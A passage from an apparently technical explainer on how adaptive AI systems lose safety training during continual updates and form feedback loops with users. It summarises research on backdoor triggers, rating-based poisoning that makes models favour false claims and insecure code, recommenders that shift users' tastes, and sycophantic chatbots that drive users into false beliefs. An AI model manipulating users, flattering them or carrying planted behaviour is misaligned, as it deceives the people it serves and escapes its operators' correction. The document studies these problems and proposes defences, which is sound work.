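For instance, if g_task is (−3, 4) and g_safe is (1, 0), their dot product is −3. The corrected gradient is (0, 4), which keeps the part of g_task that does not conflict with g_safe. The guarantee is approximate and holds only for small steps and the stored examples.

The next table compares these remedies on LLaMA2 after training on harmless data. It also includes two more remedies, one that keeps the model's internal representations close to the safe model's and one that merges the weight changes from safety training and task training.

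| Method | Attack success after maths | Attack success after code | Maths score | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66.0% | 46.4% | 24.8% | 20.7% |
| Replay with distillation | 0.5% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 18.9% |
| A‑GEM | 0.9% | 0.4% | 22.6% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 8.7% | 23.8% | 8.5% |
| Matching representations | 2.7% | 4.3% | 20.4% | 18.9% |
| Merging weights | 16.0% | 9.3% | 22.8% | 14.6% |

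The maths test had 500 problems, so a difference of two or three points could be due to chance. On harmless data, A‑GEM looks at least as good as replay. But when 10% of the training examples were harmful, attack success with A‑GEM rose to between 6.8% and 16.6% on the three tasks. Replay with distillation kept it between 1.7% and 5.9%, although the model then refused 9% to 16% of harmless borderline requests, compared with about 1% without protection.

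Matching representations needs no stored safety examples and caused few false refusals (at most 3%), but attack success jumped to 55.6% when a fifth of the maths data was harmful. Replay is therefore the safer of the two for live data whose quality varies from day to day.

### Concentrating protection on risky examples

A fixed KL penalty restrains every lesson equally, even when most of the data is harmless. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, instead adjust it during training. A small classifier reads the model's activations, or another model judges its replies, and produces a risk score *s* between 0 and 1. The score sets the weight of the penalty, β, and the new task gets the remaining weight:

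β = β_min + (β_max − β_min) × *s*

If the penalty weight β can range from 0.1 to 0.9, an ordinary batch with a risk of 0.05 gets a penalty weight of 0.14 and a task weight of 0.86. A batch with a risk of 0.9 gets a penalty weight of 0.82 and a task weight of 0.18, so the model stays close to its safe reference version and learns little from the dangerous examples.

Goel and colleagues tested this on five small models by training each on the same 300 harmful examples 20 times. Ordinary training raised the attack success rate to about 97%. A fixed constraint kept it between 4% and 14%, and the adaptive penalty kept it between 2% and 9%, so most of the protection came from having any constraint at all. The adaptive penalty had a larger advantage against backdoors, where a model learns to misbehave only when it sees a secret phrase. In four of the five models, the phrase triggered misbehaviour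 more than 90% of the time after ordinary training, 21% to 46% with the fixed constraint, and 4% to 18% with the adaptive penalty.

These results mainly concern harmful training data. Goel and colleagues report that the method also preserved safety with benign data, but harmless-looking examples pose a particular problem for it. If the classifier scores them low, the penalty falls towards its minimum just when training may be weakening the model's refusals.

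Wang and colleagues score each example by how it would change the model's weights, regardless of what its text looks like. They compute the weight change from one small training step on the example, measure how far it points towards a model trained on harmful answers, and subtract how far it points towards one trained for safety.

They sorted an ordinary instruction dataset by this score and trained Qwen3‑8B separately on five groups of 1,000 examples. Attack success rates, from the riskiest group to the least risky, were 71.3%, 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6%. Scores computed with the 8-billion-parameter model also predicted the order of risk for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions, so an operator could score the data with a smaller model than the one being trained.

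An existing reward model that scored the safety of each example's text separated the riskiest and safest groups almost as well on average, with a gap of 44 points compared with 50 for the new method. It ordered the middle groups less reliably. Wang and colleagues leave it to future work to use their scores in a defence. An operator could exclude the riskiest examples or add more replay alongside them, but would have to check what useful learning the model lost.

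### Small adapters do not prevent forgetting

Even a small LoRA adapter can produce a large change in behaviour. Alssum and colleagues used adapters in every run, including the one that ended with 66.0% attack success.

Engineers can easily undo an adapter only while it is separate from the model. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado merged each adapter into the model before training the next, as an operator might do to avoid running a growing stack of them. After a merge, engineers need a saved checkpoint or a saved copy of the adapter to recover the earlier model.

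SafeLoRA adjusts an adapter so that its changes align better with the direction of earlier safety training. In Alssum and colleagues' tests with 10% harmful data, it had little effect on task scores but left attack success at 24.4% after training on maths, 35.5% after code and 72.4% after film reviews.

### Writing safety examples that last

If stock refusals are easy to overwrite, more natural replies should last longer. Zhang and colleagues had a model explain why each request was harmful and redirect the user to something suitable. If a user asked how to follow an ex-partner secretly, the model might explain why this is stalking and give advice on handling the breakup.

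Three models received safety training with either fixed refusals or natural replies, and were then trained on 10,000 harmless instructions without replay. The table shows the share of harmful test requests that received a harmful answer before and after the second round of training.

| Model | Fixed refusals | Natural replies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5‑7B | 49% → 75% | 29% → 59% |
| Mistral‑7B | 24% → 87% | 11% → 70% |
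| Llama‑3‑8B | 42% → 80% | 35% → 61% |

Natural replies helped every model, but each still answered most harmful requests after one more round. Good safety results at release do not prevent this loss either. Another version of Mistral, which learned safety from comparisons between better and worse replies, gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of harmful requests at first, but to 71% after the harmless training. Better examples are worth writing because they improve the starting point, but an operator would need to keep replaying them. Zhang and colleagues did not test better examples together with replay.

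### From one update to many

Most of this evidence covers only one round of new training.

| Study | Rounds after safety training | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Alssum and colleagues | 1 | Maths, film reviews or code, sometimes with harmful examples |
| Goel and colleagues | 1 | Mainly harmful examples |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 | Ordinary instructions |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 | Ordinary instructions |
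| Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | 3 | Code, summaries and science questions |

Three rounds is short for a live system, and Cursor at its fastest could put Composer through them in 15 hours. Kongsilp's simulations ran for up to a year, but they tracked skill at tasks such as shopping rather than refusals. The models in the table had at most 32 billion parameters and learned the new tasks by imitating written answers. Cursor and Meta also use reinforcement learning, so the rate of forgetting in their products could be quite different.

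A small loss per update can be hard to detect. Suppose an assistant refuses 99% of harmful requests and each update removes 1% of its remaining refusals. On a test of 240 harmful requests, it would refuse two or three fewer after the first update, a difference that could easily be chance. After 33 updates, or about a week at Composer's fastest pace, it would refuse only 71%. Comparing each version with a fixed earlier checkpoint would reveal the decline. Replay also has to continue throughout the sequence of updates.

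Ruellan and Benavides-Prado provide the best evidence that this can work. With both kinds of replay, attack success ended below the original level in all six orders for both models. It is unknown whether attack success would stay below that level after 30 or 300 rounds, and by then replay might have made false refusals much worse.

### When users teach the system harm on purpose

Live systems also learn from people who want them to behave badly. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that was meant to learn from conversations on Twitter. Some users set out to corrupt it, and within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages. Microsoft took it offline and blamed a coordinated attack. Some of the offensive posts repeated users' words on request, so not all of them resulted from learning.

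Modern assistants rarely learn so directly, but users can still influence them less visibly through ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated one hostile user who could only write prompts and rate the replies. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 hostile ratings mixed with 1,800 ordinary ones. On multiple-choice questions, the model's preference for false claims about an invented animal rose from 5% to 65%.

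Diluting the hostile ratings gave little protection. With 100 hostile ratings among about 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose a false financial story 73% of the time, compared with 34% before training. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the hostile ratings all favour the same answer, while most ordinary ratings concern other subjects and so do not offset them. If that is right, a larger user base will not by itself protect a product.

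The false claims were much less likely to appear when the model answered in its own words, showing up in only 16% of open-ended answers even when half of 10,000 ratings were hostile. The attack worked better on programming, where the model used a targeted insecure setting in 60% of its open-ended solutions. The model could already write insecure code, so the ratings only had to make it more common. General test scores hardly changed in any of these cases, so an operator would have to look for the specific fault.

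The experiment used small open models and a single round of training, without the private safeguards of commercial products. It also simulated one person rather than an organised group, which could spread the same 100 ratings across many accounts so that each looked much less suspicious.

Recommenders have a related weakness that does not require dishonest ratings. In *The Like Trap* (2026), attackers planted 200 posts in a simulated social feed to lead users in stages towards the attackers' chosen content. The users, played by language models, liked the early posts, and the recommender then showed them similar ones. Posts from the final stage filled half the feed after 179 to 248 rounds, depending on the model. Limits on ratings would not have stopped this, because the likes came from the targeted users themselves. The platform would need to limit how widely it shows posts from new or connected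 accounts.

### Limiting what hostile feedback can do

The first defence is to limit each account's influence. If a company accepts at most five ratings per account in each update, someone who submits 100 ratings from one account has only five counted, and would need 20 accounts for all 100 to count in that update. The limit also has to apply over time and by subject, or the same person could contribute 100 ratings on one topic over 20 updates. Gaining influence by opening many accounts should also take effort. For instance, the company could give new accounts less weight until they have a history of ordinary use, though this would also reduce the influence of honest newcomers.

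How the company combines the ratings matters as much. Suppose 40 users each give one kind of answer a single thumbs-down, and one hostile user gives it 100 thumbs-up. The total is +60, so training would reinforce that kind of answer. If the company instead averages the ratings within each account and then across accounts, the result is about −0.95, and training would discourage it.

Robust averaging goes further by using a statistic, such as the median, that a few extreme values cannot move far. With thumbs ratings, the median amounts to a majority vote among accounts. It fails when hostile accounts are the majority, which takes only a few accounts on an obscure subject. It can also ignore an honest minority, for example if 5% of programmers notice a security flaw and complain while everyone else is satisfied. The company should require a minimum number of established accounts before ratings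 on any subject affect the shared model, and send credible reports of serious faults to a person instead of averaging them with other ratings.

Formal guarantees are at an early stage. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops a way to certify how well a learning system withstands an attacker who adapts as the system learns. Its test on ratings of assistants' replies used a simple linear reward model, so the guarantee doesn't carry over directly to the much larger networks that assistants use.

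The company can hold new ratings for two days before training on them, which gives it time to look for groups of accounts that suddenly rate the same subject and to have reviewers check a sample. But if it trains a new version every five hours, those ratings will be about a model roughly ten versions old by the time it uses them. A sensible compromise is to immediately use evidence the company can verify, such as the result of a software test, and hold back ratings that depend only on a user's word.

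If an attack still gets through, provenance records help repair the damage. For every training example, the company records the account, the time, the model version that produced the reply, and every update that used the example. If it discovers at version 20 that hostile ratings were first used in the update that produced version 14, it can restore version 13 and repeat the later updates without those ratings. Without the records, it would have to guess when the problem began and discard much more good data. The records contain personal information, so the company must restrict access to them and delete them when it no longer needs them.

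The strongest protection is to keep personal and shared updates separate. A user's feedback can immediately change her own stored preferences or a personal adapter, while the shared model learns only from patterns that many independent accounts support and that pass the safety tests. If Tay had worked this way, its abuse would mostly have reached only the people who taught it. This separation slows shared learning, because a correct report from one user reaches everyone else only after other users confirm it or the company checks it. That delay is usually worth accepting for a wrong fact or an insecure coding habit.

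## Working out when a feedback loop becomes unstable

A system can spoil its own training data even without hostile users, because what it shows people affects what they do next. The resulting errors may shrink or grow with each update, depending on how strongly the model affects the data.

### Exposure, preference and population

Suppose a video app shows a woman many clips about extreme dieting. In an exposure loop, those clips get clicks simply because the app shows them. Her tastes stay the same, but the log contains nothing about the cookery clips she never saw, so the next model ranks dieting even higher.

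In a preference loop, the recommendations change what the user wants. After a month of watching dieting clips, a woman wants more of them, so a perfectly accurate model would now recommend them.

In a population loop, the feedback comes from users leaving. If half of the app's users dislike dieting clips and 10% of this group quit each week while everyone else stays, the group's share of users falls from 50% to 26% after ten weeks. The model then has less data about the group and serves it worse, which gives the remaining members more reason to quit.

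All three loops can appear on a dashboard as a rising share of clicks on dieting clips. To tell them apart, the operator has to show some people other clips at random, follow the same users over time, and count how many have left.

### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general theory of models that change their own data. A prediction is performative if acting on it affects the outcome. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges her a higher interest rate, which makes her more likely to default.

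Let θ be the model's weights and D(θ) the distribution of data that people produce while that model is in use. Each retraining fits the new weights to data from the last version:

θ_next = the θ that minimises the average loss(z, θ), with z drawn from D(θ_last)

Three numbers determine whether this process is sure to settle:

- Sensitivity, ε, is how strongly the data respond to the model. If two versions' weights differ by a distance *d*, their data distributions differ by at most ε*d*. The theory measures the second difference by the earth mover's distance, the least average distance by which one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
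- Smoothness, β, limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change. A small change in the weights or the data changes the slope by at most β times as much.
- Strong convexity, γ, means that the loss curves upwards at least as sharply as the bowl (γ/2) × distance². It therefore has one clear minimum.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable point, where training on the data a model produces gives back the same model. Each round multiplies the distance to that point by at most εβ/γ. If any of the conditions fails, retraining never converges in some cases.

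A case with only one number shows why. Suppose an app estimates how many clicks an hour a clip will get, and gives it screen space to match. Ten clicks come from people who would look for the clip anyway, and each predicted click brings in *e* more through the extra exposure:

next estimate = 10 + *e* × last estimate

With half the squared error as the loss, β and γ are both 1 and ε equals *e*, so the condition becomes *e* < 1.

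| Retraining | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 10 | 19.98 | 259.6 |

With *e* = 0.5, the distance to 20 halves each time, while with *e* = 1.2, every increase produces a larger one. The app's users can only give a real clip so many clicks, so the unstable loop would end with the clip at that limit.

The large neural networks in recommenders and assistants do not generally have strongly convex losses, so an operator cannot use the three constants to prove that a product is stable. The guarantee is also conservative. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender with data on 18,357 people, who could alter 3 of their 10 features to look more creditworthy. Full retraining settled when people responded weakly to the model but diverged when they responded strongly. When each update was a single small step instead, the model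 settled in some cases that the theory does not cover.

### A stable point need not be a good one

Suppose clip A would get 10 clicks an hour without promotion and has *e* = 0.5, while clip B would get 8 but has *e* = 0.7 because its thumbnail is hard to ignore. A settles at 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20 clicks an hour and B at 8/(1 − 0.7) ≈ 27. The app ends up promoting B, even though fewer people would have looked for it. More retraining doesn't change this, because the app's predictions are already exactly right for both clips.

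Lower prediction error isn't a safe goal either. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish the stable point from the performative optimum, the model with the lowest error once people have responded to it. Their example is a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. In one version, a person's chance of clicking is 70%, plus a fifth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%. The stable prediction is 75%, which matches the click rate it produces. The optimal prediction is 83%, although it raises the true click rate only to 77%. The exaggerated prediction has a slightly lower squared error (0.183 against 0.188) because it makes people's behaviour more predictable.

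*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives conditions under which a developer can minimise this kind of error directly. One condition limits the sensitivity to γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining to converge. A platform that trained its recommender this way would reward the model for making users easier to predict.

### Exposure alone can make people more alike

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) isolated the exposure loop by simulating users with fixed preferences. Each of the 100 users in a community chose one item per round, influenced by their tastes and the item's rank. Ten new items arrived every round. Some recommenders trained once, after 50 rounds, and others trained after every round from the tenth to the hundredth.

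The study measured similarity with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two users have both consumed divided by the number that at least one of them has consumed. If each has watched ten clips and five are the same, the index is 5/15, or 33%. People with similar tastes naturally consume some of the same items, so the study used an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true preferences as the baseline.

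When recommenders were trained only once, users' behaviour became slightly too similar and then drifted back to the ideal level. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one kept users' behaviour more alike than their tastes justified, without a matching gain in how much they valued the items. Users who got less value also tended to be the ones whose behaviour had converged most.

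The simulation assumes that each user consumes exactly one item per round and never repeats it, and that variety has no value in itself. Two later simulations started from real consumption data. One of them, by Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, used Amazon purchases and found that individual shoppers bought a wider range of products while overall demand concentrated on a few popular ones. For example, if a gardener, a cook and a runner each start buying the same two bestsellers alongside their usual books, each buys a wider range of books, but their purchases overlap more.

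The effect is not universal. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) used retail and music data and again found that individual variety may grow as people follow more recommendations. The effect on overall demand depended on the recommender and the market, though popular items often gained.

### When tastes respond to recommendations

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) model user interests that change over time. They call a user's interests degenerate if they can drift arbitrarily far from where they began. In the simplest version, interest in an item follows the same rule as the clip's estimate, where each new value is a constant plus a multiple of the previous one. If the multiplier is above 1, interest moves further and further from its balance point as long as the platform keeps showing the item.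 How the platform chooses items affects only the speed.

In the main simulation, a recommender showed 5 of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Each click or missed click moved the user's interest in that item by a small, fixed amount. Greater accuracy made the user's interests drift faster. Recommenders with perfect knowledge of the user caused the fastest drift, followed by Thompson sampling and an upper-confidence-bound rule similar to LinUCB, while random recommendations caused the slowest. Under every system except the random one, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to five items.

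The main weakness of this result is that the simulation makes runaway interest inevitable. Its users never get bored or forget what they have seen, and friends and outside news don't affect them. The simulation shows which designs speed up this drift, but real people may not drift this way.

Planning ahead adds an incentive to change users' tastes. A recommender that maximises immediate clicks has to work with the user's current tastes, while one that maximises engagement over months can gain by first making the user easier to satisfy. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated both in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, using an environment they deliberately built to reward manipulation. The long-term system drove most users towards one region of possible tastes, where their choices were more predictable. The short-term system did the same to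 a lesser degree, so a short horizon reduces the problem without removing it.

### When selection rewards losing users

A system can also improve its measured accuracy by changing who uses it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a simulated news recommender. Readers became more loyal when they liked the top article and less loyal when they did not, and reading about a topic increased their interest in it. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader.

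The team then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Accuracy rose faster, but the audience and its interests also changed faster. Each learner was trained only to predict the next click, but the selection between learners favoured those whose audiences happened to be easier to predict.

In a smaller test that made the mechanism clearer, a learner could give up half a point in each round to gain a full point in the next. A learner rewarded only for the current round should refuse this trade, and ordinary learners did. Learners trained with population-based training often accepted it, and they accepted it more often when selection was more frequent or the population was larger.

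A company that keeps whichever version wins its A/B tests runs a similar selection process, though with far fewer versions. Each test's results should therefore include the users who left during it.

### Assistants and their users' beliefs

An assistant and one user can form a feedback loop without any retraining. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a user who updates her beliefs perfectly by the rules of probability but assumes that the chatbot is impartial. She starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round she states an opinion, and the chatbot replies with a fact that favours one side. A sycophantic reply is whatever best supports her stated opinion, even if it is invented.

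An impartial fact supports the truth 60% of the time, so each reply the user trusts multiplies her odds for the claim it supports by 1.5. She becomes 99% sure of the false claim once twelve more replies have supported it than opposed it. In simulated conversations of 100 rounds, this almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened significantly more often when even 10% of replies were sycophantic, and in half of the conversations when all of them were.

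Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced these spirals but did not end them, because it could still choose facts that agreed with her. Warning the user also reduced them only partly. Real conversations involve much more than a choice between two claims, but *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that the chatbots in its logs ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages.

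Retraining can extend such a loop to everyone. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model an assistant that learns from its users' beliefs while they learn from its answers. Each user also has some independent evidence. The trouble comes from double counting: a user hears her own opinion back from the assistant and treats it as confirmation, and the assistant then learns from her increased confidence. With *N* − 1 users, the group settles on a false belief if:

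(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

λ₁ is the weight the assistant gives to each user's stated certainty, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the assistant's. With 100 users and both weights at 0.09, the product of the two weights and the number of users is 0.81, and everyone eventually reaches the truth. With both weights at 0.11, the product is 1.21, and the group becomes confident in something false.

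Lock-in is not certain even when this formula is applied to a hundred million users. If the assistant averages its users' views instead of adding them up as separate evidence, λ₁ is about 1/(*N* − 1) and the product is about λ₂. The group then goes wrong only if people trust the assistant's certainty more than their own. The model also leaves out fact-checking and training on sources outside the loop, both of which pull beliefs back towards the truth.

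Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 language-model agents consulted a supposed expert that was really summarising their own opinions. On one topic, two opposed camps had almost merged after 200 rounds. The agents had instructions to trust the expert, so the simulation illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is. Evidence from logs of real conversations was mixed. The diversity of users' messages fell suddenly and lastingly after some new GPT releases, but it increased over time in some cases.

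### What faster updating changes

In the clip example, the update frequency does not affect whether the loop is stable. With *e* = 0.5, an error shrinks to under 1% of its original size in seven updates, which takes a week with daily updates and seven hours with hourly ones. With *e* = 1.2, the estimate passes 1,000 after 17 updates, so hourly updating reaches that point in 17 hours instead of 17 days.

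Faster updates are useful when user data help correct a mistake. If an app ranks a dull clip too high and people skip it, the next update lowers its rank, so updating sooner means fewer people are shown it. Faster updates do harm when a mistake produces data that seem to confirm it, as when a clip gets clicks because it is ranked near the top and those clicks keep it there.

The speed of updating also affects which evidence a system learns from first. A recommender on Yandex's ten-minute schedule makes 1,008 updates in a week. If a survey about regret takes seven days to come back, the recommender will have made all of those updates using clicks but not the survey. People's tastes and decisions to leave the app also change slowly, so a loop that looks stable over an afternoon may not be stable over six months. The theory of Perdomo and colleagues instead assumes that people have fully responded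 to each version before the next training begins.

Taking smaller steps fixes instability only when the updates overshoot in alternating directions. Suppose a navigation app predicts the journey time on a side road, and drivers crowd onto it when the prediction is low, so that the true time in minutes is 25 − 1.5 × the prediction. Starting from a prediction of 8, full retraining gives 13, then 5.5, then 16.75, and the swings keep growing. If each update moves only halfway to the new figure, the predictions are 10.5, then 9.9, and they settle at 10. However, the clip with *e* = 1.2 still diverges with half-sized steps, only more slowly, because every step goes in the same direction.

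### Measuring the strength of a loop

An operator can estimate *e* by experiment. Suppose engineers add 10 to the estimated hourly clicks of a random half of 400 new clips, let the app allocate screen space as usual, and find that those clips get 7 more clicks an hour than the rest. Then *e* is about 0.7. The loop is stable, but it multiplies any difference in natural appeal by 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3.

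The multiplier rises steeply near the limit, to 10 at *e* = 0.9 and 20 at 0.95. If the margin of error for *e* runs from 0.6 to 0.8, the true multiplier could be between 2.5 and 5, so the engineers should act on the upper figure. They should also estimate *e* separately for each type of content, since one category can be above 1 even when the average is safe. This test measures only the exposure loop. To measure preference and population loops, they would need to randomise users instead of clips and follow them for months, including those who leave.

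### Weakening a loop

Random exposure adds data that do not depend on the model's past choices. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if at least a share α of the effect is absent, the factor that governs convergence falls from εβ/γ to (1 − α)εβ/γ. If the clip with *e* = 1.2 gets a share α of its training data from random displays, which average 10 clicks, the rule becomes next estimate = 10 + 1.2(1 − α) × last estimate.

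| Share of random data | Result |
|---|---|
| 0% | Grows without limit |
| 25% | Settles at 100 |
| 50% | Settles at 25 |

The loop becomes stable once random displays make up more than 17% of the training data, but at 25% the clip still ends up with ten times its natural figure. Few platforms would show that many random items. They could instead randomise 2% of displays and count each one about 16 times in training, which brings the share to 25% but makes the estimates noisier.

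The randomness also has to continue. Jiang and colleagues found that a little noise in a perfectly informed recommender made users' interests drift faster, because it helped the system discover the items that shifted interests most. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the drift. A steady supply of new items helped more, since it limits how often anyone sees the same one, but the perfectly informed recommenders still caused drift.

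Correcting for exposure addresses the cause more directly, by weighting each click according to how likely the system was to show the item (inverse propensity estimation). If the correction removes half of the clicks that come from exposure, *e* falls from 1.2 to 0.6. Chaney and colleagues found in a preliminary test that weighting increased users' benefit and reduced homogeneity. It doesn't stop a preference loop, because once the woman has come to want dieting clips, her clicks are genuine and a correct weighting keeps them.

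Diversity constraints limit how much of a person's feed can come from one source or subject. The Amazon simulation suggests that limiting each feed separately is not enough, because every feed could meet the limit while showing the same ten hits. The operator also needs to limit each item's share of total exposure. These constraints contain the damage but don't correct the underlying estimates.

### Penalising changes in preference

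Carroll and colleagues went further and trained the recommender to avoid changing users' tastes. Their method trains a model of how users' tastes evolve, uses it to predict the effect of a new recommender before release, and rewards items that would also have appealed to the user under "safe" preferences. They defined safe preferences in two ways, as the user's initial tastes and as the tastes the user would have developed with random recommendations. The table shows total scores when the team knew the simulated users' true preferences.

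| Recommender | Engagement | Appeal to initial tastes | Appeal to tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-term with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced the long-term system's engagement by 30%, but its choices now matched its users' earlier preferences. The ranking stayed the same when the team replaced the true preferences with estimates from past behaviour. This is encouraging, but the estimates relied on knowing the general rule the simulated users followed when choosing items, and nobody knows that rule for real people.

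Choosing the baseline is harder than computing the penalty. If the baseline is a person's initial tastes, the penalty gives the system an incentive to keep those tastes the same. If someone started with beginners' guitar lessons and grew to love jazz, that change would count as a failure. An earlier recommender may also have shaped the initial tastes, so the penalty could preserve a change it was meant to prevent.

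Random recommendations allow for growth, but they are not neutral either. If 60% of an app's catalogue is celebrity gossip, the "natural" course is the one people would take when about 60% of their recommendations are gossip. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare with someone who could see everything and choose freely, but no such person exists, so they use random recommendations instead.

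Krueger and colleagues prefer to remove the incentive to change people rather than add an incentive to keep them the same, because people should be free to change their minds after a good argument. Their method rotated learners between separate copies of the environment so that no learner would benefit from changing its users. It worked in the small tests but failed in the news simulation.

A platform could instead ask its users which changes they welcome, for example by showing the guitarist how his listening has changed over a year. This avoids imposing a baseline, but he would judge the changes by his current preferences, and a recommender that had changed those enough would get his approval.

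## Measuring what adaptive systems do to their users

Researchers who simulate feedback loops have to assume how people respond to what a system shows them. Field studies can measure that response, and researchers have now run several large ones on social media. Most measured political attitudes. Nearly all compared one way of ranking posts with another, so they give only indirect evidence about what happens when a system learns faster from its users.

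### What each research design can show

In an audit with automated accounts, software imitates a user and records what the platform recommends. Haroon and colleagues ran 100,000 such accounts on YouTube and argued that the platform directed right-wing users to extreme videos (reviewed in Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*). Audits can also measure how quickly a recommender adapts. In another YouTube audit, accounts with a partisan history switched to moderate videos. The sidebar recommendations shifted to match after about 30 videos, while the homepage took longer (The Brighter Side of News, *YouTube's algorithm isn't radicalizing people, study finds*). Audits cannot measure harm to users, because automated accounts have no opinions to change.

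Observational logs record what real people do, but they cannot establish whether recommendations caused it. Ribeiro and colleagues followed nearly 6 million commenters across more than 330,000 YouTube videos and found that people who commented on moderately fringe channels were more likely to comment later on more extreme ones. Recommendations may have led these people there, or they may have been heading that way already.

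A short randomised experiment can show whether recommendations cause changes in users, because chance decides who gets which recommendations. But it usually lasts minutes or days, and often runs on an imitation of the platform. Experiments on the platform itself can last for months and include many more people, but researchers normally need the company's cooperation, and the company can change its algorithm halfway through without telling them.

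Independent re-ranking lets researchers change what users see without the platform's permission. Volunteers install a browser extension that reorders, removes or adds posts before they appear on the screen. The extension doesn't work in mobile apps, where people do most of their scrolling, and recruitment is expensive. One team had budgeted $20 per installation but found that advertising cost $50 to $90, according to Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update*. Recruiting the 15,000 users it had hoped for would have cost at least $750,000 instead of $300,000.

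None of these designs easily isolates live adaptation. Suppose a woman switches from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one. The new feed orders posts by predicted engagement, adds posts from strangers, and changes in response to what she clicks. If her opinions shift, any of the three could be responsible. Re-ranking posts with an extension has a different problem, because the platform's own algorithm keeps learning for both the treated and control groups. To measure adaptation alone, an experimenter would have to keep the ranking method the same and vary only how fast it learns, which requires access to the platform's training system.

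### Engagement against stated preference

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared what Twitter's algorithm selected with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 users each judged about 20 tweets in random order. Half were the first ten the algorithm would have shown them, and half were the ten most recent from accounts they followed.

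Differences are given in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely the ratings vary. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD) than the recent tweets did. If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 SD means the algorithm's average tweet was angrier than about 68% of the recent ones. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. Readers also felt worse about the other side after reading the algorithm's political tweets (0.17 SD).

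Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall (0.06 SD) but its political tweets lower (0.18 SD). Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. On politics, then, engagement and stated preference conflicted.

Ranking by stated preference was a partial remedy. When Milli and colleagues kept only the ten tweets each user most wanted to see, anger and partisanship fell, but mostly because users had rejected tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the other side hardly changed. A version that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets did much better. Both versions could choose from only about 20 tweets, half of them picked by the algorithm, so a platform choosing from its whole catalogue might get different results.

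The comparison may also understate the algorithm's influence. People follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, and writers learn to produce what it promotes, so the chronological feed already shows some of the algorithm's effects.

### Switching the algorithm off, and on

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that these users spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, while the amount of uncivil content they saw fell on Facebook. After three months, their polarisation, political knowledge and other main attitudes had not changed significantly.

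A later experiment suggests a different explanation for this result than the one many people accept, that feed algorithms have no political effect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 active US users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About three quarters of them had been using the algorithmic feed, so the team could measure the effect of switching it off as well as on.

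Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, turning on the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 SD and made opinions on policy and current events 0.12 SD more conservative. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Turning off the algorithm had no comparable effect on the 3,759 people who started with it on. Neither change significantly affected party loyalty, hostility between parties or wellbeing.

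The asymmetry likely arose because people followed new accounts, particularly those of conservative activists, while they had the algorithm. Those accounts stayed in their feeds after they switched it off. The chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not.

People who had chosen a chronological feed may also have been easier to influence in ways the survey did not record. The result did not change when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other background characteristics, but they can't rule out a difference in personality.

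An operator can roll back to an earlier model, but users keep the accounts they followed and the opinions they formed while the newer model was in use.

### Slanted videos and re-ranked posts

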